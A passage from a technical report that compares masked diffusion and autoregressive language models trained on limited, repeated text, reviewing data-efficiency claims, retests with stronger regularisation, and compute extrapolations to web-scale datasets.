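| PIQA | 50 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| RACE | 25 | 25.3 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 48.9 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
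| SciQ | 25 | 58.1 | 68.7 | 67.8 | 79.1 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 22.3 |

The diffusion model scored higher on eight of the nine tests when both models were trained on 100 million tokens, and on seven at 500 million, usually by about three points. Several of these scores are so close to random guessing that a small lead means little. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), both models trained on 100 million tokens scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The diffusion model's advantage is clearest on SciQ (science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), where scores were well above chance and it led by 4 to 11 points.

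One objection is that choosing models by validation loss could be unfair to the autoregressive ones, since benchmark scores can keep rising after validation loss starts to rise. To see why, Ni and colleagues tracked a 1-billion-parameter autoregressive model through 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Once the model overfitted, its loss on multiple-choice questions rose faster for wrong answers than for right ones, so it kept getting better at picking the right option even as it got worse at predicting text in general.

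To address this objection, Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested autoregressive models trained for as many epochs as the diffusion models. With the extra training, the autoregressive model's HellaSwag score at 100 million tokens rose from 27.4% to 29.0%, still below the diffusion model's 30.2%, and its SciQ score fell from 58.1% to 50.5%. So the choice of autoregressive model explains part of the diffusion models' lead on some tests, but not most of it.

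### Where the threefold figure comes from

Ni and colleagues used more text and relied mainly on benchmarks. In their main experiment, they trained 1-billion-parameter models of both kinds on 96 billion tokens each, varying the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion (192 epochs) to 96 billion (one epoch). The benchmarks were HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Both have four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%.

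When trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens, the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one and ended about level with an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. Ni and colleagues concluded that diffusion models are more than three times as data-efficient. They say "more than" because the diffusion model was still improving after the autoregressive model had stopped. Ni's August post had already given this figure, based on the same two models.

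This is a data-efficiency multiplier, unlike a ratio of repetition constants, because it measures how many times more unique text the autoregressive method would need to match the diffusion method. But it comes from a single match at one model size, and a better-trained autoregressive model might have reached the same scores with less than 1.5 billion tokens, which would lower the multiplier.

The table of benchmark scores above allows a rough check of the multiplier, because one of its autoregressive models was trained on five times as much unique text as the other. The diffusion model trained on 100 million unique tokens slightly beat the autoregressive model trained on 500 million on SciQ, LAMBADA, RACE and WinoGrande. It did worse on the other five tests, by as much as 8 points on COPA. The multiplier on these tests was therefore around five at best and often lower, which is consistent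 with a figure of about three.

Ni and colleagues found that the crossover came later as the amount of unique text increased. It occurred with 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, but with more than 1.5 billion unique web tokens it didn't occur within the budget of 96 billion processed tokens. At 10 billion unique tokens, that budget allowed fewer than ten epochs, and autoregressive models did only slightly worse than with 96 billion fresh tokens.

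The diffusion models might still have caught up with longer training, but these results show that the compute needed for a crossover rises with the amount of text. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a rule in which compute rises faster than the amount of text. The largest web dataset with a crossover had about 1.5 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, 24,000 times as many.

### A test on ten billion tokens of code

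In a much longer comparison, Ni and colleagues trained a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 epochs, or about 1.5 trillion tokens processed. Code suits a test of scarcity because the supply of good code in a single programming language can be this small.

The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one, but the timing depended on the test. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the crossover came early in training. On HumanEval, a similar set, the diffusion model caught up only near the end. With somewhat less compute, it would have come out ahead on MBPP but not on HumanEval. Ni and colleagues suspect that the test format caused the difference. They gave the models three worked examples before each MBPP problem and none before each HumanEval problem. If they are right, the crossover depends partly on how researchers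 present the problems.

Ni and colleagues report that the diffusion model ended up on a par with leading autoregressive code models trained on trillions of unique tokens. Those models also differ from it in training data and methods, so the comparison within the matched pair is better evidence. It shows that the crossover isn't confined to datasets of a billion tokens or less, at least for code.

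### What makes the crossover earlier or later

Ni and colleagues also varied text quality, model size and model architecture, one at a time. In each case the models trained on 1 billion unique tokens for 96 epochs.

Both kinds of model scored higher on benchmarks as the quality of their training text rose from low to medium to high, with all the text drawn from the same source. The autoregressive models gained slightly more, so the crossover came a little later with better text. Diffusion should therefore take longer to catch up on heavily filtered text than on unfiltered web pages. Although benchmark scores were highest with the high-quality text, validation loss was lowest for the medium-quality text.

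As the models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, the diffusion models learned faster and kept improving, while the autoregressive models got worse. Even the smallest diffusion model ended up ahead of every autoregressive model. The autoregressive models were overfitting badly, though. Eight billion parameters is a lot for 1 billion unique tokens, and a compute-optimal model trained on them once would have about 50 million. Stronger regularization might have let the autoregressive models benefit from their size, so the results are less encouraging for diffusion at frontier scale, where models are far larger, than they first appear.

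The pattern was similar for sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many large models use this design because it reduces the computation needed to run them. Ni and colleagues compared a sparse model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token, with ordinary dense models of 1 and 8 billion.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
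|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1 billion, dense | 8 billion, dense | 8 billion, sparse |
| Masked diffusion | 8 billion, dense | 8 billion, sparse | 1 billion, dense |

Extra parameters hurt the autoregressive models, most of all the sparse ones, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Both dense and sparse diffusion models benefited from the extra parameters, which in the sparse model helped most on MMLU, a benchmark that depends on factual knowledge. The diffusion model overtook its autoregressive counterpart at every level of sparsity.

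### How far diffusion models can repeat text

Ni and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model on 1 billion tokens for 480 epochs to find out how much it could learn from a small body of text. It scored 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, compared with 41% and 29% for the autoregressive model, and was still improving when training stopped. The HellaSwag score is impressive for so little text, but the MMLU score is only eight points above random guessing. Repetition can help a model make better use of a text but can't add facts that the text lacks.

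Diffusion models avoid overfitting only within limits. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no overfitting in up to 800 epochs, but Ni and colleagues did when they trained models of several sizes on small amounts of text for up to 1,000 epochs. As with autoregressive models, overfitting came later with more unique text and sooner with larger models, and benchmark scores usually kept improving for some time after the validation loss began to rise.

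Ni and colleagues estimate from preliminary experiments that, on repeated text, a diffusion model needs at least 100 times as much training compute as an autoregressive one for each to reach its best performance, though the figure varies with model size and the amount of text. Prabhudesai and colleagues found a factor of 29 in their experiments. The two estimates are compatible because they come from different models and both groups stopped some runs before the diffusion models had finished improving. By either estimate, diffusion is the better choice only for a developer who has far more compute than an autoregressive model could use on the same text.

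Heavy repetition also makes some results harder to trust. Ni and colleagues warn that a model trained on the same text hundreds of times is more likely to memorise it. If the training text includes benchmark questions, they could affect the scores more than in an ordinary run.

### Settings taken from autoregressive training

Both groups used training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that earlier researchers had tuned for autoregressive models. Both argue that this puts diffusion at a disadvantage and that their results may understate its lead. This is plausible, because nobody had spent comparable effort tuning diffusion models.

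However, the settings weren't ideal for the autoregressive models either. Developers arrived at them mostly by training on plentiful text for one or a few epochs, which is different from training on the same text for fifty. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, a common default, and Ni and colleagues used the same value in their code experiment. That is about a thirtieth of what Kim and colleagues found best for repeated training on a small set of text. Identical settings make a comparison fair only if they suit both kinds of model equally well. Random masking already restrains overfitting in diffusion models, so a lack of other restraints probably hurts the autoregressive models more.

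The loss reported for diffusion models is an upper bound, while the loss for autoregressive models is exact. This comparison works against diffusion, so it can't have created the lead that Prabhudesai and colleagues found. Ni and colleagues rely more on benchmarks, whose results depend on the choice of test and its format. Both kinds of measure give the same ranking, so the lead is unlikely to come from a flaw in either one. A weak autoregressive baseline could still explain it, because that would affect both measures.

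### Two explanations of the advantage

Prabhudesai and colleagues explain the advantage as a form of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the same material), because random masking makes the model predict each text in many different orders. This variety also makes diffusion models learn slowly at first, because they can't specialise in one order and they get feedback only on the words hidden in each pass.

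Ni and colleagues name three causes of the diffusion models' advantage. The models can predict words in any order, which lets them learn relationships that run from right to left, as they often do in code. They can also apply more computation to each piece of text, both in training and in use. The third cause is the noise that random masking adds to the training examples. Ni and colleagues think the noise helps mainly when text is scarce, and that the other two are advantages in general.

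The two groups tried to isolate these causes by changing the autoregressive models. Prabhudesai and colleagues first hid some of the input tokens or randomly switched off parts of the attention mechanism, through which the model draws on earlier tokens. Neither change lowered the validation loss of a 140-million-parameter model. They then trained a 278-million-parameter model on reordered text. With 16 different orders, its loss after 100 epochs came close to that of a diffusion model. Most of these orders were fairly mild, made by adding random shifts to the tokens' positions, with a typical shift of at most 15 places in a sequence of 2,048. A model may therefore get most of the benefit from a small fraction of the possible orders.

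Ni and colleagues got a different result when they added noise to a 1-billion-parameter autoregressive model. They hid between 10% and 90% of the input tokens and, separately, applied dropout at the same range of rates. Both methods clearly helped at moderate levels. The best masking rate was 10%, and very high rates ruined the model. Even the best versions stopped improving well below the diffusion model's scores. The two studies' results may differ because a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 96 epochs overfits heavily, which leaves more overfitting for noise to correct. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested noise on a much smaller model after 50 epochs, close to the size and length of training at which their autoregressive models did best.

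Together, these experiments make the variety of prediction tasks the best-supported explanation. The role of extra computation is less clear. In the main runs by Ni and colleagues, both kinds of model were the same size and processed the same number of tokens, so they used about the same training compute. Vicentino measured this directly in the small comparison on children's stories, where the diffusion model processed only 4.5% fewer tokens per second. Extra training compute therefore can't explain why one model overtakes the other within such a run, but it does explain how diffusion models can keep improving long after autoregressive models have stopped.

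### Training one model on both objectives

If the variety of prediction tasks is what matters, a developer might be able to add them to an autoregressive model instead of replacing it. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, tried this by training 50 models with different mixtures of the autoregressive and diffusion objectives. Each model had 470 million parameters and processed 32 billion tokens. They varied the amount of unique text by repeating smaller samples, the smallest of which had 250 million tokens and was repeated 128 times.

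The method does not change the architecture. Some processors train the model to predict the next token from the earlier ones, while others train it to restore masked tokens, and all update the same weights. The finished model can generate text from left to right like an ordinary autoregressive model, using the same amount of compute.

The purely autoregressive and diffusion models behaved as in the two larger studies. The autoregressive models learned quickly and began to overfit at around 32 repetitions, while the diffusion models learned slowly but didn't overfit. A mixture of the two kinds of training did at least as well as the better one alone at every level of repetition. The scores below are averages over nine tests with the model working from left to right, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

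| Repetitions | Autoregressive share in the best mixture | Score of the mixture | Score of autoregressive training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63/64 | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 19.1 | 9.4 |

At 128 repetitions, the mixture scored twice as high as autoregressive training alone. At one repetition, the difference was small enough to be noise. Samuel and Charpentier found no benefit from mixing for up to about 16 repetitions when the model worked from left to right. They recommend choosing the mixture so that the autoregressive objective gets about 16 passes over the text and diffusion gets the rest. At 128 repetitions, that is an autoregressive share of one eighth.

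Even the best mixture at 128 repetitions scored well below a model that had processed 32 billion fresh tokens once, so repetition only partly made up for having less text. But a developer could get the resistance to overfitting without giving up autoregressive models. Samuel and Charpentier used the common weight decay of 0.1 throughout, so their results don't show how much of the benefit stronger regularisation could provide without masking.

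## Retests against better-regularised autoregressive models

Both original teams used a weight decay of only 0.1, so the autoregressive models that diffusion beat may have been overfitting needlessly. From September 2025, other groups trained autoregressive models on small, heavily repeated datasets with stronger regularisation, and two of them also trained diffusion models for comparison. In both comparisons, the best autoregressive model did about as well as diffusion or better. But neither group tuned its diffusion model as carefully, so these results are weaker evidence for autoregressive models than they appear.

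### Tuning weight decay

Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked how good a model anyone could train on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. They began with a standard recipe, keeping weight decay at 0.1 and tuning the learning rate, the number of epochs and the size of the model. With this recipe, making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

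They then tuned weight decay as well. At each update, weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction, which in the usual optimiser equals the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. The model keeps relearning patterns that recur throughout the text, but a detail that occurs in only one passage tends to fade before training returns to it. For each model size, the team adjusted the settings until raising or lowering any single one no longer reduced the loss.

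| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

The two largest models needed 32 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, every increase in size helped, and the loss closely followed the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The second term shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so 3.43 is the estimated lowest loss that a single model of any size could reach on this text. The best loss under the standard recipe was 3.75.

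### From a lower loss to a data multiplier

To express this gain as an amount of text, Kim and colleagues also ran the standard recipe on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve of loss against unique tokens. According to that curve, the standard recipe would need about 460 million tokens to reach a loss of 3.43. Dividing this by the original 200 million gives better tuning a data-efficiency multiplier of 2.29.

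The figure is easy to check roughly. The fitted curves fall towards a floor of about 1.92, with an exponent of about 0.235. At 200 million tokens, the standard recipe is 1.83 above the floor and the tuned recipe 1.51 above it, so the multiplier is

(1.83/1.51)^(1/0.235) ≈ 2.3

Because the exponent is so small, a modest fall in loss is equivalent to a large increase in text, and small errors in the loss are magnified in the same way. The estimated limits varied by up to 0.02 when the team repeated the training with different random seeds, which is enough to change this multiplier by about 0.1.

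Ensembles produced a larger gain. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. One explanation for the gain is that each model picks up different features of the text. Three models of 300 million parameters each together achieved a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The ensembles did best when each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, so that it overfitted slightly. As the number and size of the members increase, the loss is estimated to approach 3.17.

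| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Multiplier at the fitted limit | Multiplier of the best models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, weight decay 0.1 | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Tuned ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The last column comes from one model with 1.4 billion parameters and an ensemble of five such models, so it needs no extrapolation to infinitely large models. Even without extrapolation, the ensemble's multiplier is larger than the "more than three" that Ni and colleagues estimated for diffusion. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different text and one measured loss while the other used benchmarks. Ni's autoregressive model also had a fixed size, so it was a weaker baseline, which inflates the diffusion multiplier. Still, a developer can apparently save about as much text by tuning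 and averaging autoregressive models as by switching to diffusion.

Running an ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute as running one of them. Kim's group reduced the compute needed by training a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, which preserved 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The best ensemble also beat the best model trained with ordinary weight decay by about 9% on average across three benchmarks.

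Q Labs has since pushed ensembles further, reporting a multiplier of ten from 100 million tokens in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Its ensemble had 18 billion parameters in total, with 1.8 billion in each model. Q Labs runs a public contest for the lowest loss on a fixed 100 million tokens with no limit on compute, so entrants have good reason to use methods that would require far too much compute at ordinary scale.

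It is uncertain whether such multipliers hold for larger datasets. The fitted curves for all three of Kim's recipes have nearly the same floor and exponent, which implies that the multipliers stay constant as datasets grow. But the largest dataset used to fit them had only 1.6 billion tokens.

### A retest on three billion tokens

Kim and colleagues trained no diffusion models, but Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared them directly with autoregressive models in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens of mixed web text, code and mathematics for 120 epochs, then tested them on six benchmarks. Nearly half of the best model's lead over the ordinary autoregressive model came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, so the table also shows the averages without it.

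| Model | Average score (%) | Average without LAMBADA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 46.83 | 47.38 |
| Autoregressive with masked input | 47.98 | 48.10 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.08 | 48.15 |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95 | 49.77 |
| Autoregressive, MLP dropout 0.1 | 51.30 | 50.23 |

Diffusion beat the ordinary autoregressive model by a little over one point, but either of two small changes to the autoregressive model improved it by more than that. The ranking is the same with or without LAMBADA.

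The type of dropout made a large difference. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Switching off 10% of the attention weights at random stopped the validation loss from rising but barely improved the benchmark scores. Dropout of 10% or 30% in the MLP layers improved both, but 50% was too much. Weight decay was still helping at 0.5, the highest value the team tried, so a higher value might have raised the autoregressive scores further.

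The comparison favours the autoregressive model in two ways. Gao's group tried many variants of it but only one version of diffusion, which gave the autoregressive model more chances to score well. The diffusion model's validation loss was also still falling after 120 epochs. Prabhudesai's diffusion models needed around 500 epochs to reach their best loss, although on much less text. Longer training might therefore have raised the diffusion score, but it would have used correspondingly more compute.

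### A retest of the original experiment

Xu and colleagues, mostly at the University of Michigan, came closest to repeating the original experiment. They used 100 million unique tokens and copied the diffusion settings of Prabhudesai and colleagues. They trained diffusion and autoregressive models at three sizes, first with ordinary weight decay and again with strong weight decay (0.8 for the smallest size and 1.6 for the other two). The table gives the validation losses.

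| Parameters | Diffusion, ordinary | Autoregressive, ordinary | Diffusion, strong | Autoregressive, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.65 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.47 |
| 257 million | 3.60 | 3.88 | 3.48 | 3.42 |
| 664 million | 3.68 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 3.37 |

With ordinary weight decay, the diffusion models did better at every size, by 0.14 to 0.30. With strong weight decay, the autoregressive models did slightly better at every size. Xu's group concludes that weak regularisation of the autoregressive models largely explains the advantage the original teams reported for diffusion.

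The loss curve that Kim's group fitted can roughly convert these differences in loss into amounts of text. At 257 million parameters, diffusion's lead of 0.28 under ordinary weight decay corresponds to nearly twice as much unique text. Under strong weight decay, diffusion trails by 0.06 and would need about a fifth more text to catch up. The conversion is approximate because the two groups split text into tokens differently, which shifts the loss.

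The tuned autoregressive models also trained for only 16 or 32 epochs, compared with 500 or 800 for the diffusion models, so they processed 25 to 31 times fewer tokens. If the two methods reach the same loss, a developer has no reason to choose diffusion unless it has some other advantage, such as faster generation.

Strong weight decay also helped the diffusion models, lowering their loss by 0.07 at 140 million parameters and by 0.29 at 664 million. Under ordinary weight decay, the largest diffusion model reached its lowest loss after 141 of its 500 epochs. Random masking isn't enough to prevent overfitting when a model has several parameters for each unique token.

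### Whether masking does more than regularise

If strong weight decay can cancel the lead that diffusion gets from random masking, the simplest conclusion is that masking is one of several regularisers. Both original teams think masking does more than regularise, partly because it trains the model to predict words in many orders.

Gao and colleagues tested this with the masked-input model in their table, an ordinary autoregressive model trained with a random share of the earlier words hidden. The share varies between 0 and 100% from one sequence to the next, as in diffusion training. The model still predicts only the next word, using only earlier ones. Its average score was within 0.1 points of the diffusion model's, and the two validation-loss curves were almost identical. In this experiment, hiding part of the input accounted for nearly all of diffusion's gain, so word order contributed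 little.

Xu and colleagues asked whether masking adds anything once weight decay is already strong. They call their method masked-input regularisation. For each training sequence, the program makes a second copy with some tokens hidden, and the model does next-word prediction on both:

loss = (loss on the clean copy) + λ × (loss on the masked copy)

In the example "The ferry leaves at noon", the model makes its usual five predictions on the clean copy. On the masked copy, "The ▢ leaves ▢ noon", it has to predict "leaves" from "The ▢", "at" from "The ▢ leaves", and "noon" from "The ▢ leaves ▢". It can't rely on having memorised the exact words before "noon", because some of them are missing. The best results came from hiding between 0 and 50% of the tokens and setting λ to 0.4. The second copy roughly doubles the compute needed for training, but the finished model generates text in the ordinary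 way, with no extra compute.

This lowered the loss at all five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and with each of five random seeds. The average reduction was only 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The method also helped on computer code at every size. Masking therefore has an effect that weight decay doesn't, but it is small. At 257 million parameters, masking lowered the loss by about 0.02, whereas switching from the ordinary recipe to the strongly regularised one had lowered it by 0.46.

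Xu's group estimates that masked-input regularisation has the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much unique text, based on experiments with 200 to 400 million tokens. Like Kim's figure of 2.29, this compares the estimated limits for infinitely large models. The gain they measured at 1.4 billion parameters is smaller, equivalent to about a tenth more text on Kim's curve. The benchmark gains are also modest. Scores rose on six of eight measures, but the largest increase, from 45% to 55%, was on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test where guessing gives 50%.

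### Other ways to vary the training text

Other kinds of noise besides masking are also useful. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tried several on an autoregressive model with 150 million parameters, trained on 75 million unique tokens. The noise changes only the training examples, and the team tested every model on ordinary next-word prediction.

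| Change to the training examples | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.015 |
| Hide 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 |
| Reverse the word order in half the sequences | 3.910 |
| Sometimes predict a word up to five places ahead | 3.870 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens with random ones | 3.841 |
| Light random replacement, reversed order and predicting ahead together | 3.805 |

Random replacement worked better than masking, perhaps because a wrong word is harder to spot than a gap. Reversing the word order helped as much as masking did, which somewhat supports Prabhudesai's view that training on different word orders is useful. Rearranging sequences so that the model fills in a missing middle section helped little, and the model overfitted as early as it did without any changes.

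The weight decay in these experiments was 0.033, a third of the usual setting. Chen's results therefore show that varied examples reduce overfitting in a weakly regularised model, but not how much they would help a strongly regularised one. Most of the gains would probably shrink, going by Xu's experience with masking.

Samuel and Charpentier's work on mixing the two objectives has a similar gap, but one of its results is harder to attribute to regularisation. Even without repeated text, models that used the diffusion objective for at most a sixteenth of their training did substantially better than pure diffusion models when tested with access to words on both sides. Overfitting wasn't a problem there, so the improvement must have come from what the models learned through next-word prediction. The result also suggests that developers can get much of the benefit of diffusion training by using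 it for a small part of training.

The best regulariser depends on the kind of training. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a specialised subject. Accuracy in mathematics peaked after about 50 passes over 100 million tokens of mathematical text and then fell sharply. The loss on predictable tokens stayed close to zero, while the loss on the hardest quarter of tokens fell and then rose. The team therefore hid only tokens from the more predictable half, and hid more of them as training went on. On models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this worked better than weight decay, ordinary dropout or random noise in the word representations. Kim's group also found that stronger weight decay didn't help in continued pretraining, although it was very effective for models trained from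 scratch.

### How masking discourages memorisation

Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give a mathematical account of why masking regularises. They study a puzzle in which each example is a string of random +1s and −1s followed by an answer. The answer is the product of k entries at secret positions, which the model has to discover.

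Suppose that k is 2, so that any two of the two secret entries and the answer determine the third. If a mask hides exactly one of these three linked entries, the model can work it out from the other two. If it hides two or three of them, or only irrelevant entries, the model can only guess at each hidden value. The safest prediction is then zero, halfway between +1 and −1, and the training loss penalises anything more confident. For a masking rate drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that exactly one linked entry is hidden is 1/(k + 2). When k is 2, only a quarter of the masks therefore give the model something to learn from, while the rest push its predictions towards zero.

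A model that has memorised its training strings will make confident predictions where it should make none, so this penalty works against memorisation. With ordinary training, models typically memorise examples of this puzzle and learn the general rule only much later, if at all. Huang and Mirzasoleiman trained a small transformer with random masking, and it learned the rule without this delay. Language is far less clear-cut than the puzzle, since a partly hidden sentence nearly always contains some useful clues. But the theory fits the retests, in which diffusion models behaved like models with a fixed amount of regularisation built in.

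### Why the original teams could not close the gap

Both original teams had tried to improve their autoregressive models, and both found that diffusion models still performed better. The teams tried different methods and had different amounts of text per parameter.

| Team | Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Changes to the autoregressive model | Best result against diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
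| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 140 million | 0.7 or less | attention dropout of 25% to 75%; masked input | far behind |
| Ni and colleagues | 1 billion | 1 | masked input and dropout, each at 10% to 90% | behind |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 5 | weight decay up to 0.5; dropout of 10% to 50%; masked input | ahead |
| Xu and colleagues | 140 to 664 million | 0.15 to 0.7 | weight decay of 0.8 or 1.6, with learning rate and epochs also tuned | about level |

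Gao's models had the most text per parameter, so they were the least prone to overfitting and the easiest to fix with mild regularisation. That can't explain Xu's result, because Xu's models had even less text per parameter than Ni's. The more likely explanation is that neither original team raised weight decay above 0.1. Kim's group found that the best values were 0.8 and 1.6 at the closest ratios of text to parameters it tested, so Ni's autoregressive models probably had about a tenth of the weight decay they needed.

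Some of the remaining disagreements have plausible explanations. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no benefit from attention dropout, which Gao's group later found to be the least useful kind of dropout. Heavy masking at a fixed rate severely degraded Ni's model. Gao's group varied the rate over the full range, so many sequences were only lightly masked, which may be why masking did no harm in their tests.

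The reason masking failed for Prabhudesai and colleagues is less clear, since Chen's group got a distinct improvement from it with a model of almost the same size. Prabhudesai's group hid tokens by excluding them from the attention calculation, while Chen's replaced them with a special symbol. Chen's model also had weaker weight decay, which left more overfitting for masking to correct.

None of these retests covers the largest original experiment, in which Ni and colleagues used 10 billion tokens of code. At about six tokens per parameter, that experiment is closest to Gao's, where a little dropout was enough to reverse the ranking. The same might well happen with code, but testing this would require another run of 1.5 trillion tokens.

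Models need less regularisation as the supply of text grows. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Xu's group found that the best weight decay fell from 3.2 with 100 million unique tokens to 0.8 with 400 million, at the same learning rate. Frontier developers have far more text per parameter than any of these groups, so their usual regularisation settings are probably closer to the best ones. Their models also overfit less, so there is less overfitting for diffusion to reduce.

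### What could still favour diffusion

Xu's retest compared tuned autoregressive models with diffusion models that were not fully tuned. The team searched for good values of weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs for the autoregressive models, then gave the diffusion models the same weight decay and left their other settings unchanged. The autoregressive models' learning rates were 5 to 15 times higher than those of the diffusion models.

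How much weight decay shrinks a model's weights also depends on the learning rate. At 257 million parameters and the peak learning rate, a weight that nothing reinforced would shrink by about 46% during one pass over the text in the autoregressive model, but only about 6% in the diffusion model. The borrowed weight-decay setting was therefore much milder for the diffusion model, and proper tuning could lower its losses further. The masking rates can also be tuned. Huang and Mirzasoleiman concentrated on the most informative rates and improved the pretraining results of an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model by up to 8.8%.

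The reported diffusion loss is also an upper bound, and the strongly regularised models are close enough for this to affect the ranking. In the example from Turok and colleagues, the exact loss was about 0.05 below the bound. In a much larger study, *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models and scored the diffusion models with both the bound and the exact loss. At a training compute of 10^20 FLOP, their fitted curves for standard masked diffusion also differ by about 0.05. Exact scoring alone reduced the compute gap with autoregressive models from 17.8 times to 12.8 times.

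If the same correction applied to Xu's models, diffusion would still be behind at 140 million parameters (3.53 to 3.47), nearly level at 257 million, and ahead at 664 million (3.34 to 3.37). Both estimates of the correction come from models that hadn't trained on the same text hundreds of times, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

Diffusion models may also gain more from size. Even without the correction, the autoregressive lead under strong weight decay fell from 0.11 to 0.06 to 0.02 as the models grew. If this continued, larger diffusion models would reach a lower loss than autoregressive ones, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Autoregressive models can also be improved further. With masked-input regularisation, Xu's 664-million-parameter autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.33, level with the corrected diffusion figure, and ensembles could lower it again.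 Nobody in these retests tried ensembles of diffusion models, which might also benefit.

Even if diffusion leads by 0.03 at that size, the lead is equivalent to only about a tenth more text on Kim's curve, far less than the threefold advantage in the original comparison. The estimate could change with scale, since the largest diffusion model in either retest had 664 million parameters and the largest dataset had 3 billion tokens. The newer experiments by Wang, He and colleagues are bigger, but they were designed to compare how much compute the models need when text is plentiful, and they don't test heavy repetition.

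## How much compute the diffusion advantage would need at web scale

Nobody has trained matched diffusion and autoregressive models on repeated text at anything close to web scale. Ni and colleagues trained the largest matched pair on 10 billion unique tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Researchers estimate results at larger scales by fitting formulas to small runs and extrapolating. Prabhudesai and colleagues published a formula for the compute at which diffusion should match autoregressive training. For web-sized datasets, it gives thousands of times the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI lists.

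### The critical-compute law

Prabhudesai and colleagues had already fitted the repetition formula to both kinds of model, so they could predict the loss of each for any training compute C and any number of unique tokens U. They then took the difference:

gap(C, U) = diffusion loss − autoregressive loss

The gap is positive at low compute, where autoregressive models do better, and negative once diffusion has overtaken them. The critical compute is the value of C at which the gap is zero. On logarithmic scales, the critical compute for different dataset sizes falls close to a straight line:

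log10(U) = 0.460 × log10(C) − 1.050

Solving for C gives about 192 × U^2.174, where the exponent is 1/0.460. For 100 million tokens, log10(U) is 8, so log10(C) is 9.05/0.460 = 19.67, and C is about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. This is plausible because it lies between the compute used for the team's best autoregressive model on 100 million tokens (4.3 × 10^18 FLOP) and its best diffusion model (1.2 × 10^20 FLOP).

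The table compares the critical compute with two training runs. One is a single compute-optimal autoregressive pass over the same text, which takes 0.3 × U² FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. The other is xAI's Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and 100 trillion is roughly the amount of good unique web text in the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues.

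| Unique tokens | Critical compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal autoregressive pass (FLOP) | Ratio of the two | Critical compute relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^15 | 16,000 | a ten-millionth |
| 10 billion | 1 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^19 | 35,000 | 1/500 |
| 15 trillion | 8 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^25 | 125,000 | 17,000 times |
| 100 trillion | 5 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^27 | 170,000 | 1 million times |

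The law implies that Grok 4's compute would be enough for a crossover on at most 170 billion unique tokens, less than 0.5% of Qwen3's training set. Ten times as much compute would raise that limit by a factor of only 2.9.

By this law, diffusion gains an advantage only long after text has become scarce. The text needed for compute-optimal training is proportional to the square root of compute, so a developer at the critical compute for 15 trillion tokens could train compute-optimally on about 350 times as much text (the square root of the 125,000 in the ratio column), if it existed. At the point where Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to run out, developers would have enough compute for only about four times the unique text available.

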